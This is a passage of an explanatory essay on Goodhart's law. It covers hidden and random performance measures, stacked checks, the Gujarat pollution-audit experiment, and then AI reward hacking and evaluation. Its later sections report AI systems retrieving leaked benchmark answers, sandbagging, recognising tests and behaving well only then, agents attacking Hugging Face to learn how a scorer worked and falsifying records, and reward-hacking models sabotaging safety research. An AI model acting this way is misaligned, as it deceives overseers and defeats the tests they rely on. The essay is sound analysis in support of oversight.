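According to Manheim, a secret measure works only if people understand the goal without it, since otherwise the rewards look arbitrary and motivate nobody. The organisation also has to collect the data unnoticed, which is impossible if staff must sit a test. Over time, people can work out the measure from who gets rewarded. Managers may also leak it, especially if their own superiors judge them by the same results. Secrecy therefore suits measures that an organisation uses once and then changes, as when examiners write new questions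 each year.

Random weights last longer because they cannot leak before they are drawn. The employer announces the possible measures and later decides at random how much each one counts. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, modelled when this works better than announcing the weights in advance. In their model, the employer needs two tasks done, and only the employee knows which he finds easier.

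Suppose the employee has ten hours and slightly prefers task A. An open scheme that pays £5 an hour for either task earns him £50 however he divides his time, so he spends all of it on A. The employer could instead announce that a coin toss will pick one task to earn £10 an hour, while the other earns nothing. Ten hours on A would bring him either £100 or nothing, but five hours on each would bring £50 for certain. The average pay is the same either way, so an employee who dislikes risk will divide his time almost equally.

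An employee who cared only about average pay would still spend all ten hours on A. Ederer and colleagues prove that some open scheme is better in that case. The same is true if the employer already knows which task the employee finds easier, or does not much need both tasks done. Even when random weights work, the employer has to pay people more to accept the added risk. Measured results depend partly on luck, and if only one task counts heavily, good luck on the other cannot make up for bad luck on that one. In the model, random weights are worth the extra pay when the employee only slightly prefers one task, when luck affects both tasks alike, or when the employee strongly dislikes risk and luck has little influence on the results.

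These results come from a model, but some evidence from practice supports them. Ederer and colleagues cite research finding that published report cards on American hospitals and doctors encouraged them to avoid sick patients. The Chinese graduates also did better work, on most of the available measures, when they did not know which supervisor would evaluate them.

An employer can also wait until the work is finished before choosing how to weight the measures, and ignore any that people have obviously gamed. This makes favouritism possible. If one candidate for promotion scores 9 for sales and 5 for service, and another scores 5 and 9, a manager who has seen the scores can choose weights that make either of them win. Manheim suggests having someone uninvolved choose the weights, or using a lottery whose rules the employer has fixed beforehand. With either method, people still learn only at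 the end of the year what counted, too late to adjust their work.

### Several checks on one claim

Adding measures can protect work that would otherwise be neglected. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's rating, art, science and sport count for nothing. Manheim argues that even a crude measure of arts teaching would discourage the school from dropping it. However, testing more subjects does not stop pupils from cheating in all of them.

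Adding inspectors also helps less when they all miss the same false claims. Suppose three inspectors check every claim, and each catches half of the false ones. If their chances of catching a claim are independent, each inspector catches half of what the previous ones missed, and only 12.5% of false claims escape. If all three read the same documents in the same way, they catch the same half, and 50% escape.

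Most real checks probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a fifth of false claims are undetectable by inspection, and each inspector independently catches 62.5% of the rest. Each inspector still catches half of all false claims.

| Number of checks | False claims that escape if checks are independent | If a fifth are invisible to every check | If all checks miss the same half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
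| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 24% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20% | 50% |

Hiring more inspectors soon achieves very little if they all miss the same kinds of false claim. The share they catch may also fall over time, because people who learn what the inspectors miss will make false claims of that kind. An organisation can test whether its checks share these weaknesses by planting false claims and recording whether the checks miss the same ones.

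Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, a November preprint on AI agents that work for one user over a long period, states the general rule. If check k detects a false claim with probability sₖ, and the checks are independent, then

gaming rate ≤ (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_K).

Su acknowledges that independence fails if the agent can influence which check it faces. It could also fail without such influence, for example if two AI reviewers trained on similar data make similar mistakes.

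Another weakness is that the proof limits only the chance that a false claim escapes detection, while Su defines the gaming rate as the share of claimed successes that are false. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims and 80 are false. Three independent checks would catch 70 of the false claims, leaving 10 alongside 20 true ones. A third of the accepted claims would be false, although the formula gives a limit of 12.5%.

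Checks can reduce false claims by deterring them. If each of three checks catches half of all false claims, and a false claim gains £100 when missed and costs £100 when caught, cheating loses £75 on average when the checks are independent. It breaks even when they all miss the same claims. However, Su's simulation gives little support for using several measures. The gaming rate was 11.5% when the simulated agent was judged on several measures and 11.7% when it was judged on success alone.

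Additional checks also cause more false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly fail 5% of honest claims, and a claim must pass all three, 14% of honest claims will be rejected.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as companies commonly do in financial accounting. As safeguards, the rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, allowed it to disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

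Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audit results unreliable. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. Many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

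Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. The study included all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and they randomly chose about half for the new rules. These made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
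- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced. Half of these *back-checks* took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

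The researchers also did back-checks at plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors or the regulator. The auditors' readings there were 0.30 standard deviations too low on average, and 29% falsely showed that a plant met the legal standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a much lower reading would have looked more suspicious.

Under the new rules, auditors reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher relative to the back-checks, closing 50 to 70% of the gap. False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The improvement remained when the researchers compared the same firm's reports under the two sets of rules, so it did not come only from more honest firms joining the new system.

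Duflo and colleagues also checked whether the plants polluted less, using a separate emissions survey about six months after the last audits. Plants under the new rules emitted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which is consistent with the regulator reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for those far above the limit. Honest audits would probably have less effect if nobody punished bad results.

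The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Random assignment would help little if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. Comparisons outside the randomised design suggest that paying auditors for accuracy in the second year brought a further improvement.

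The study therefore provides little evidence that any one of the changes would work on its own. Requiring plants to change auditors periodically is a cheaper reform, but the old system already required this after three years and still produced false reports.

Under the new rules, each audit cost nearly twice as much, and the back-checks were an extra expense. Three plants in ten submitted no audit in either year, much as before. Two years may be too short for plants to find ways round the system. The colleges had no business to win from these plants because they never audited them. But if the system became permanent, plants and auditors would have more reason to try to influence the back-checks.

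### Fewer layers and smaller organisations

Better audits leave the hierarchy as it is, whereas Mowshowitz wants to change the hierarchy itself. *Protecting Large Projects Against Mazedom* gives his nine recommendations for an organisation that has to grow:

1. Do fewer things and stay smaller.
2. Have as few levels of hierarchy as possible.
3. Give people a personal stake in the results.
4. Give them a mission they care about.
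5. Hire carefully, and dismiss people who behave as managers do in a maze.
6. Promote and reward carefully.
7. Defend the organisation's culture.
8. Avoid doing business with other mazes.
9. Start again from time to time.

Mowshowitz argues for these remedies but does not test them. He thinks they can only delay an organisation's decline, so his list ends with starting again. One reader on LessWrong said they had first disliked the advice to be smaller and to start again, because it seemed to rule out success, but later decided that these steps generally make success easier. This is encouraging, but it is only one person's experience.

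With fewer levels, each manager supervises more people. Cutting the five levels in the company of 16,807 workers to three would put about 26 people under each manager instead of seven. If each relay keeps 90% of the important information, 73% of it would reach the top instead of 59%. But a manager with a 40-hour week would have about an hour and a half for each subordinate instead of nearly six, and so might rely more on measures.

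Research on flatter firms suggests that removing levels does not necessarily give people lower down more freedom. *The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2006), a study of more than 300 large American companies, found that more managers had come to report directly to the chief executive, with fewer levels between the chief executive and division heads. *The Flattened Firm* (Wulf, 2012) presents evidence that flatter companies can end up with more control at the top, rather than the delegation that advocates of flat firms usually promise. Flattening might still help against mazes, since a chief executive who is closer to the work has less need of other managers' opinions.

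Small firms may also need some hierarchy. Saerom Lee (2022), in *The Myth of the Flat Start-up*, found that among video-game start-ups, taller hierarchies were associated with less creative success but more commercial success. None of this research measured how much people gamed their targets or whether self-promoters rose faster, so it shows some drawbacks of flattening without testing the benefit Mowshowitz expects.

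Mowshowitz also suggests that large organisations turn new products into separate companies. The parent or an investor then has to judge the new company from outside. *Create a Full Alternative Stack* proposes that the company and its funder agree in advance on milestones and the funding that each milestone releases, an arrangement it takes from biotechnology. The company would then not need to impress its funders in other ways unless it was about to fail. The milestones become targets, however, so the arrangement depends on how hard they are to fake. A successful clinical trial would be much harder to fake than a number of registered users.

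Giving everyone in a large organisation a real stake in its results is also hard. If 10,000 employees share a fifth of a company equally, one who destroys £1 million of its value loses £20. Mowshowitz recommends tying people's stakes to the part of the organisation they run and keeping them responsible for it for longer. The plant manager who skips maintenance would then be more likely to be there when the machinery breaks. But managers would also lose money through local bad luck, and good ones may be promoted later.

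Mowshowitz advises against promoting people by "objective criteria". If colleagues can alter the figures, office politics still decides who rises, and if they cannot, nobody has a reason to care about the people around them. Yet firms may promote their best salespeople partly to avoid the lobbying that comes with subjective judgement. Judgement also has to come from people who can recognise maze behaviour. If firms dismiss people for it, an ambitious manager can accuse a rival of it.

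### Using measures to start an investigation

An organisation can also keep a measure but stop tying rewards to it. Manheim suggests that managers could use figures that might have decided bonuses to find out who is falling behind and who could help them. The blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* recommends using several overlapping measures, replacing them regularly, and having them trigger a thorough investigation instead of an immediate reward or penalty.

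Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 branches falsify their accounts. A statistical test flags 90% of these and 5% of the honest branches, so it flags 18 guilty branches and 49 honest ones. If the company dismissed the managers of all the flagged branches, nearly three in four of those dismissed would be innocent. It could instead send auditors to the flagged branches. It would then pay for 67 visits, but the honest managers could show their records.

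People may still game the measure to avoid an investigation, and the organisation may later use it for rewards. Manheim gives the example of a British reading test for young children. Its designers meant it to find pupils who needed help, but it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. An investigation also achieves nothing if nobody acts on its findings, as happened with the reports on scheduling problems in the veterans' department before the Phoenix scandal.

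The same blog post also argues that worrying about Goodhart's law suggests a manager is controlling people too closely. Following the management theorist Stafford Beer, it recommends agreeing with a unit on what it should produce and what resources it may use, then leaving the method to the unit. If the manager measures the result itself, people have no stand-in to game. One of its examples is a vaccination programme that aims to reduce smallpox cases.

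Delegation seems to work well in some places. Manheim cites research by Imran Rasul, Daniel Rogger and Martin Williams which found that autonomy worked better than extensive monitoring in civil services. But according to the blog post, hardly any manager has a completely trustworthy unit to delegate to. A reader also pointed out that a government sees only the smallpox cases that someone has detected and reported, and can lower that number by testing less. Most results reach a manager through somebody's report, so it still matters who keeps the record. The reader gave the example of a central bank, which should be accountable for inflation but should not compile the inflation statistics.

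### Fairness and accountability

Secret criteria, random weights and personal judgement make it harder for people to know what they should do or to prove unfair treatment. But openness can encourage gaming. *U.S. News* published the formula for its ranking of American law schools. Ederer and colleagues describe schools that cut the number of full-time students to raise their typical test score, and schools that created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. The magazine then signalled that it would disclose less about its methods. That may reduce gaming, but a school that drops ten places will find it harder to check whether the ranking contains a mistake.

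Hidden rules can also protect the people who apply them. Manheim notes that managers who can choose when to apply a measure may use it to justify promotions they have already decided on for other reasons. An employee who does not know the rule cannot show that the manager has misapplied it. Manheim thinks public authorities have a stronger duty than private companies to be fair and resist corruption, so secrecy will often be harder for them to defend.

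The Gujarat experiment kept much less secret. Auditors knew that back-checks would cover 20% of readings, and the researchers showed them how the formula scored their first-year work before tying their pay to accuracy. The auditors did not know which readings the colleges would repeat. They all faced the same odds and could prepare only by measuring properly, so keeping the selection secret seems much fairer than hiding the scoring criteria.

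## How AI systems game their training and tests

Developers of AI systems also need measures that resist gaming, both to train a system and to test whether it is capable and safe. Either kind of score can go up without the system doing what the developers want, which is called *reward hacking*.

### How training raises a score

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that has learned to continue a text in a plausible way. Developers commonly make it more helpful by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*:

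1. The model writes pairs of answers to the same request, and people say which answer in each pair they prefer.
2. Developers use these choices to train a second program, the *reward model*, which can give any answer a score.
3. The language model writes more answers, and the reward model scores them.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the language model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat many times.

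The goal is an answer that people would approve of if they examined it carefully, and the measure is the reward model's score. Developers can score code by whether it passes automated tests.

Training makes any behaviour that raises the score more common, whether or not the system has anything like an intention to cheat. If the people rating answers slightly prefer longer ones, the answers may keep getting longer. If a program can pass its tests by exiting before they have run, training will make early exits more common too.

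A score can also be an incomplete measure of quality without any gaming. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined code written by an *AI agent*, a system that carries out many-step tasks with little supervision. METR very roughly estimated that code that passed all the human-written tests still needed an average of about 26 minutes of repair, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on the whole job.

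### When a higher score makes answers worse

Researchers need many judgements of answer quality to find out when a rising score stops helping, and paying people for them is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the answers with the gold one. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

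The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. The gold score then follows

R = d(α − βd).

Here d is the distance between the selected answers and the model's usual ones. It is the square root of a standard statistical quantity, the KL divergence, which for best-of-n equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and β is how quickly that gain wears off. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen only for illustration, the formula gives these results:

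| Answers to choose from, n | Distance, d | Gold score, R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0.00 |

Choosing among 22,000 answers is then about as good as choosing among six. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from values of n up to 1,000 and found that it still held at 60,000. Reinforcement learning follows a similar formula, with log d in place of the second d.

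Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall, because with such noise the gold score would keep rising, as ability did in the hiring model. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors have a different distribution, such as a heavy-tailed one, or another of Manheim and Garrabrant's four types also contributes. Larger reward models and more data gave better results. Penalising the language model for moving far from its starting point achieved no more than stopping early would have, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings.

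Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern in much simpler systems, such as a program that learns to cross a small grid. They generated pairs of rewards, treated one as the goal and the other as the measure, and optimised the measure with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, a result they call "common (albeit not universal)". The percentage depends on how they generated the pairs, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in commercial systems.

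Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation, which a small example illustrates. Suppose an agent has 12 minutes, a real repair takes two minutes, a faked one takes one, and the score counts both equally. Training increases both kinds together until the agent makes four of each, which uses all its time and scores 8. Training can then raise the score only by replacing each real repair with two faked ones, so the agent ends up making 12 faked repairs and no real ones. Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping training before the true reward can start to fall. They prove that this works, but the method requires a limit on how far the measure can differ from the goal.

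In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far optimisation can safely go. They found that the best attainable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In the simplest version of this law, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by about 40%. The law fitted their experiments well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model. They advise letting the system move further from its starting point as the number of comparisons grows, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

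Doing without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that methods which train directly on people's preferences can also over-optimise, and that much the same formula describes the results in both cases.

### What an AI system can fake cheaply

Spence's condition, that a signal must cost more for those who lack the quality, helps to show which test results developers can trust.

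An AI system that can't write a working program can't easily fake success at the task unless it can game the checker or find the answer. But a capable system can easily fail on purpose by giving a wrong answer, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A system that would misbehave elsewhere can also behave well during a test as easily as one that never misbehaves, provided it recognises the test.

| Result | Which systems can easily produce it | What it shows |
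| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on a sound test | Only those with the ability | The system has the ability |
| Success when the answer has leaked | Any that can find or remember the answer | Access to the answer |
| Failure | All of them | Little about what the system could do |
| Good conduct in a recognisable test | Any that recognise the test and know what testers want | Little about conduct elsewhere |

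### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. In each, an AI system must make a change that a human programmer has already made, and automated tests check the result. Developers of leading AI systems used to report their scores on it routinely.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. Engineers found that at least 59.4% of the problems were faulty. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used a different name would fail.

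The answers had also leaked. Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems, so its training data must have included them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A system that works only from the description would fail a problem like the one with the unmentioned name, so passing it is better evidence that the system has memorised the repair than that it is skilled.

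OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated pipeline with human supervision classified 27.4% of the 731 public problems as broken, and a separate review by engineers put the share at 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. If 30% of the problems are broken, a system that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken problems are easier to pass because their tests accept incomplete repairs.

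A system can also look up the answer during the test. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes a study by Cursor, which makes a programming tool. An AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that in 63% of the successful ones the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web. When Cursor removed the project's history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

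Retrieved repairs made up about 55 points of the original score, but sealing the test lowered it by only 14, a smaller fall than one might expect from the 63%. The model could apparently have solved most of those problems itself, but looked up the answers because they were available. The estimate is uncertain because blocking the internet also removes legitimate help and the auditor may have made mistakes. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but its own model did worst, dropping from 74.7% to 54.0%.

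Poolside, another developer, caught a similar leak while training a model. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend. Staff became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, and they found that the model was reading the solution from stored project history. Goodhart had compared targeted and untargeted monetary totals in the same way.

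### How often systems take the shortcut

*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to test whether AI systems would take them. Judges classified the final solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions, and the rate ranged from 16.3% to 82.5% between tasks. Instructions that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only about six percentage points. The rate in ordinary work may be much lower, because these tasks were full of planted shortcuts.

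It is unclear whether more capable systems cheat more. In Cursor's study, sealing the test lowered an older Claude model's score by less than a point and a newer one's by 14 points. The drops were generally smaller for OpenAI's models. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable. However, the benchmark stayed the same, and a system has less need to cheat on a problem it can solve, so better models may still cheat on harder problems.

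Developers can make cheating less rewarding by adding a second check that the agent can't access. In the tasks in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the agent can read one scorer and sometimes edit it. A separate evaluator then recalculates the result on data the agent never sees. A large gap between the two scores suggests gaming.

### Three estimates for one system

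Cheating also makes it hard to measure a system's ability. METR summarises ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the system extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

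| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

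A system that cheats has not shown whether it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success is too generous. The system may still be able to do the task, since Cursor's results suggest that systems often cheat on problems they could solve. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the system was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

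### Agents that studied the scorer

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

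The agents had already found a way to produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would check the record of their work and reject answers reached in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built this check. The agents still spent much of their effort on ways to fool the scorer or alter the records, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

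An honest agent given an impossible task could only have reported failure, as an honest manager in the veterans' hospitals would have had to do under the 14-day target. The agents believed they faced a stricter check, which made faking harder but did not make honest success possible, so they put more work into faking. The case also shows why overseers need records that an agent cannot change. METR relied heavily on AI tools to read the material and says these tools are often unreliable, so its account of the agents' motives is less certain than its finding that the attack happened.

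### Recognising a test

Such conduct was visible, but an AI system may also recognise that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and behave well only while someone is checking.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and programming sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families they compared.

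Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, but they cite evidence that some models wonder about it unprompted. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found that in some sets of runs Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested up to a third of the time. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% by the end. These figures probably understate how often models recognise a test, because they can do so without mentioning it.

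A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than 1% between settings in how often they complied with requests. Another study found that voiced awareness had little effect on behaviour. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed models' behaviour on safety tests by altering the internal signals associated with awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model voiced awareness too often for the results to be reliable.

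Tests can become much weaker evidence even if AI systems recognise only some of them as tests. Suppose 10% of systems would misbehave in real use, and that these systems misbehave in half of the tests they don't recognise and none of the tests they do. If they recognise no tests, a system that passes ten independent tests has only about a 0.01% chance of being one that would misbehave in real use. If they recognise 80% of tests, the chance is 3.7%. If they recognise every test, the chance stays at 10% however many tests the system passes.

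METR therefore found some reassurance in GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating, because if OpenAI could detect this, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR adds that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Good conduct is easy to produce, so such a model would look the same as one that had really improved. Distinguishing them would require evidence that the model cannot easily control.

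### Does reward hacking spread?

AI models that learn to cheat on programming tests can also start to misbehave in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises a study reported in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to cheat during training on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and fake agreement with their developers' aims.

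Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with an openly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. They then put it in situations unrelated to programming. In one, it acted as an AI trading assistant that could expand its role by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse across these situations than models that had not.

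Telling the models during training that their only goal was to pass the tests, and that reward hacking was acceptable, prevented this. Models trained with these instructions still cheated as they had learned to, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never cheated. The harm therefore seems to come less from the cheating than from its association with misconduct. Anthropic had also found that such instructions worked, but Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit.

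Before the model learned to cheat, they also trained it on about 56,000 invented documents to try to give it a favourable view of reward hacking. It then described reward hacking favourably and kept to this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not been trained on the documents. The model's stated opinions poorly predicted how later training would affect it.

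These experiments show that the spread can happen. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes earlier work in which minor hacks led to new ones in other settings. The experiments do not show how often this happens in products. Jose and Stastny encouraged cheating and made honest success impossible, the situations were artificial, and another AI model judged the misconduct.

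### How training differs from promotion

Training a system on a gameable score has a similar result to promoting people on a gameable measure, but training changes the system itself, whereas promotion can change who is at the top without changing anyone's character. Trained systems are closer to Jackall's ambitious managers, who remade themselves to fit what their organisation rewarded.

A company that promotes the wrong person still has other managers, who may object. But if a developer trains an AI system badly and runs a thousand copies of it, all of them have learned the same bad habit. Using some copies to check the others may then add little, because they may all miss the same faults.

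But overseers can repeat an AI system's training or tests under different conditions, whereas no employer can make a manager repeat the past ten years under a different bonus scheme. Cursor ran the same model on the same problems with and without access to the answers. Jose and Stastny trained one model with faulty tests and another with sound ones, and compared the results. A developer can also go back to an earlier version of the system.

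Overseers can also examine a system's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a simple statistical tool could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied. The tool scored above 0.7 for each model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. That is far from perfect, but internal activity should be harder for a system to fake than good behaviour.

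Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often reveals an attempt to cheat. It remains useful as evidence only while training does not reward systems for what they write there. If developers penalised a system whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating, it might cheat less or just mention cheating less. METR credits OpenAI for not training on the reasoning in this way, and says that an ordinary test before release cannot establish whether a model is merely getting better at evading its monitors. Establishing this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

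## How the developers of AI are measured and checked

Only the developer can grant that access, so anyone who wants to know whether an AI system is safe also has to judge the company that built it. The company is then the agent, and the public and its governments are the principal. They can't judge the company by waiting for a disaster, because even one careless enough to have a 5% chance of causing a disaster each year would have a 77% chance of causing none in five years.

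Arnold thinks poor feedback of this kind makes organisations that work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) especially vulnerable to becoming mazes. Their researchers are not sure what counts as progress, and work that seems to help with alignment may also make AI systems more capable and so more dangerous. Managers then have little except the work's appearance to judge it by. He describes a charity whose office manager privately asked colleagues not to mention problems in a shared channel, because a superior would see them. The charity took months to dismiss the office manager. Only logistics were at stake, but Arnold asks how the same habits would affect a research project that turned out to speed up dangerous capabilities.

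He gives no evidence that alignment organisations do worse than other organisations with vague goals, such as universities. Staff at alignment organisations may also care more about the mission than most employees do, which Mowshowitz counts as a protection.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Companies can test their models for safety, but the scores may mostly reflect general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. It then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their rankings on various safety benchmarks.

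Ren and colleagues examined two benchmarks that developers used to measure alignment with human preferences. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations scored by a language model, had a rank correlation of 0.79 with capability. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the correlation was 0.62. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so these two benchmarks were much like additional capability tests. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*.

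A correlation of 0.62 leaves about 60% of the variation in ranks unexplained. A valid safety test could also correlate with capability, if abler models make fewer dangerous mistakes. The correlation is more useful for deciding how much credit a developer deserves, since a score that would have risen anyway is weak evidence of the developer's efforts. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report this correlation, but warn that a low one does not make a benchmark good. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers may differ for current ones.

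### Anthropic's index of automated research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude does. As AI does more of this work, people may find it harder to understand or control the resulting systems. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and that more than 90% was at AL3 or above.

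The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, staff messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude analysed how people and AI did the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

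Anthropic chose the measure, supplied the records and used its own product to do the scoring. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. The line between AL3 and AL4 matters most, because most of the work is close to it. If the rater put one in ten AL3 tasks a level too high and made no other mistakes, the true share at AL4 would be about 19%.

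Anthropic might want the figure to be high to impress investors, or low to reassure regulators. Little depends on it yet, but that would change if companies agreed to slow down and used such an index to check one another. A company could then lower its score by having staff add a few unnecessary instructions to each task, so that AL4 work looked like AL3.

Anthropic also reported that its monitoring system blocked over 20,000 of the more than one billion decisions its research and engineering agents made in August, or about one in 47,000. A low rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor was lenient, and a company could lower the rate by making the monitor more lenient. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

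Safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one sample week in July. The company calls computing power an imperfect measure because some safety research needs little of it. The share also depends on what Anthropic labels as safety, so it is open to the same confusion Ren and colleagues found in benchmarks.

### Evaluators inside the companies

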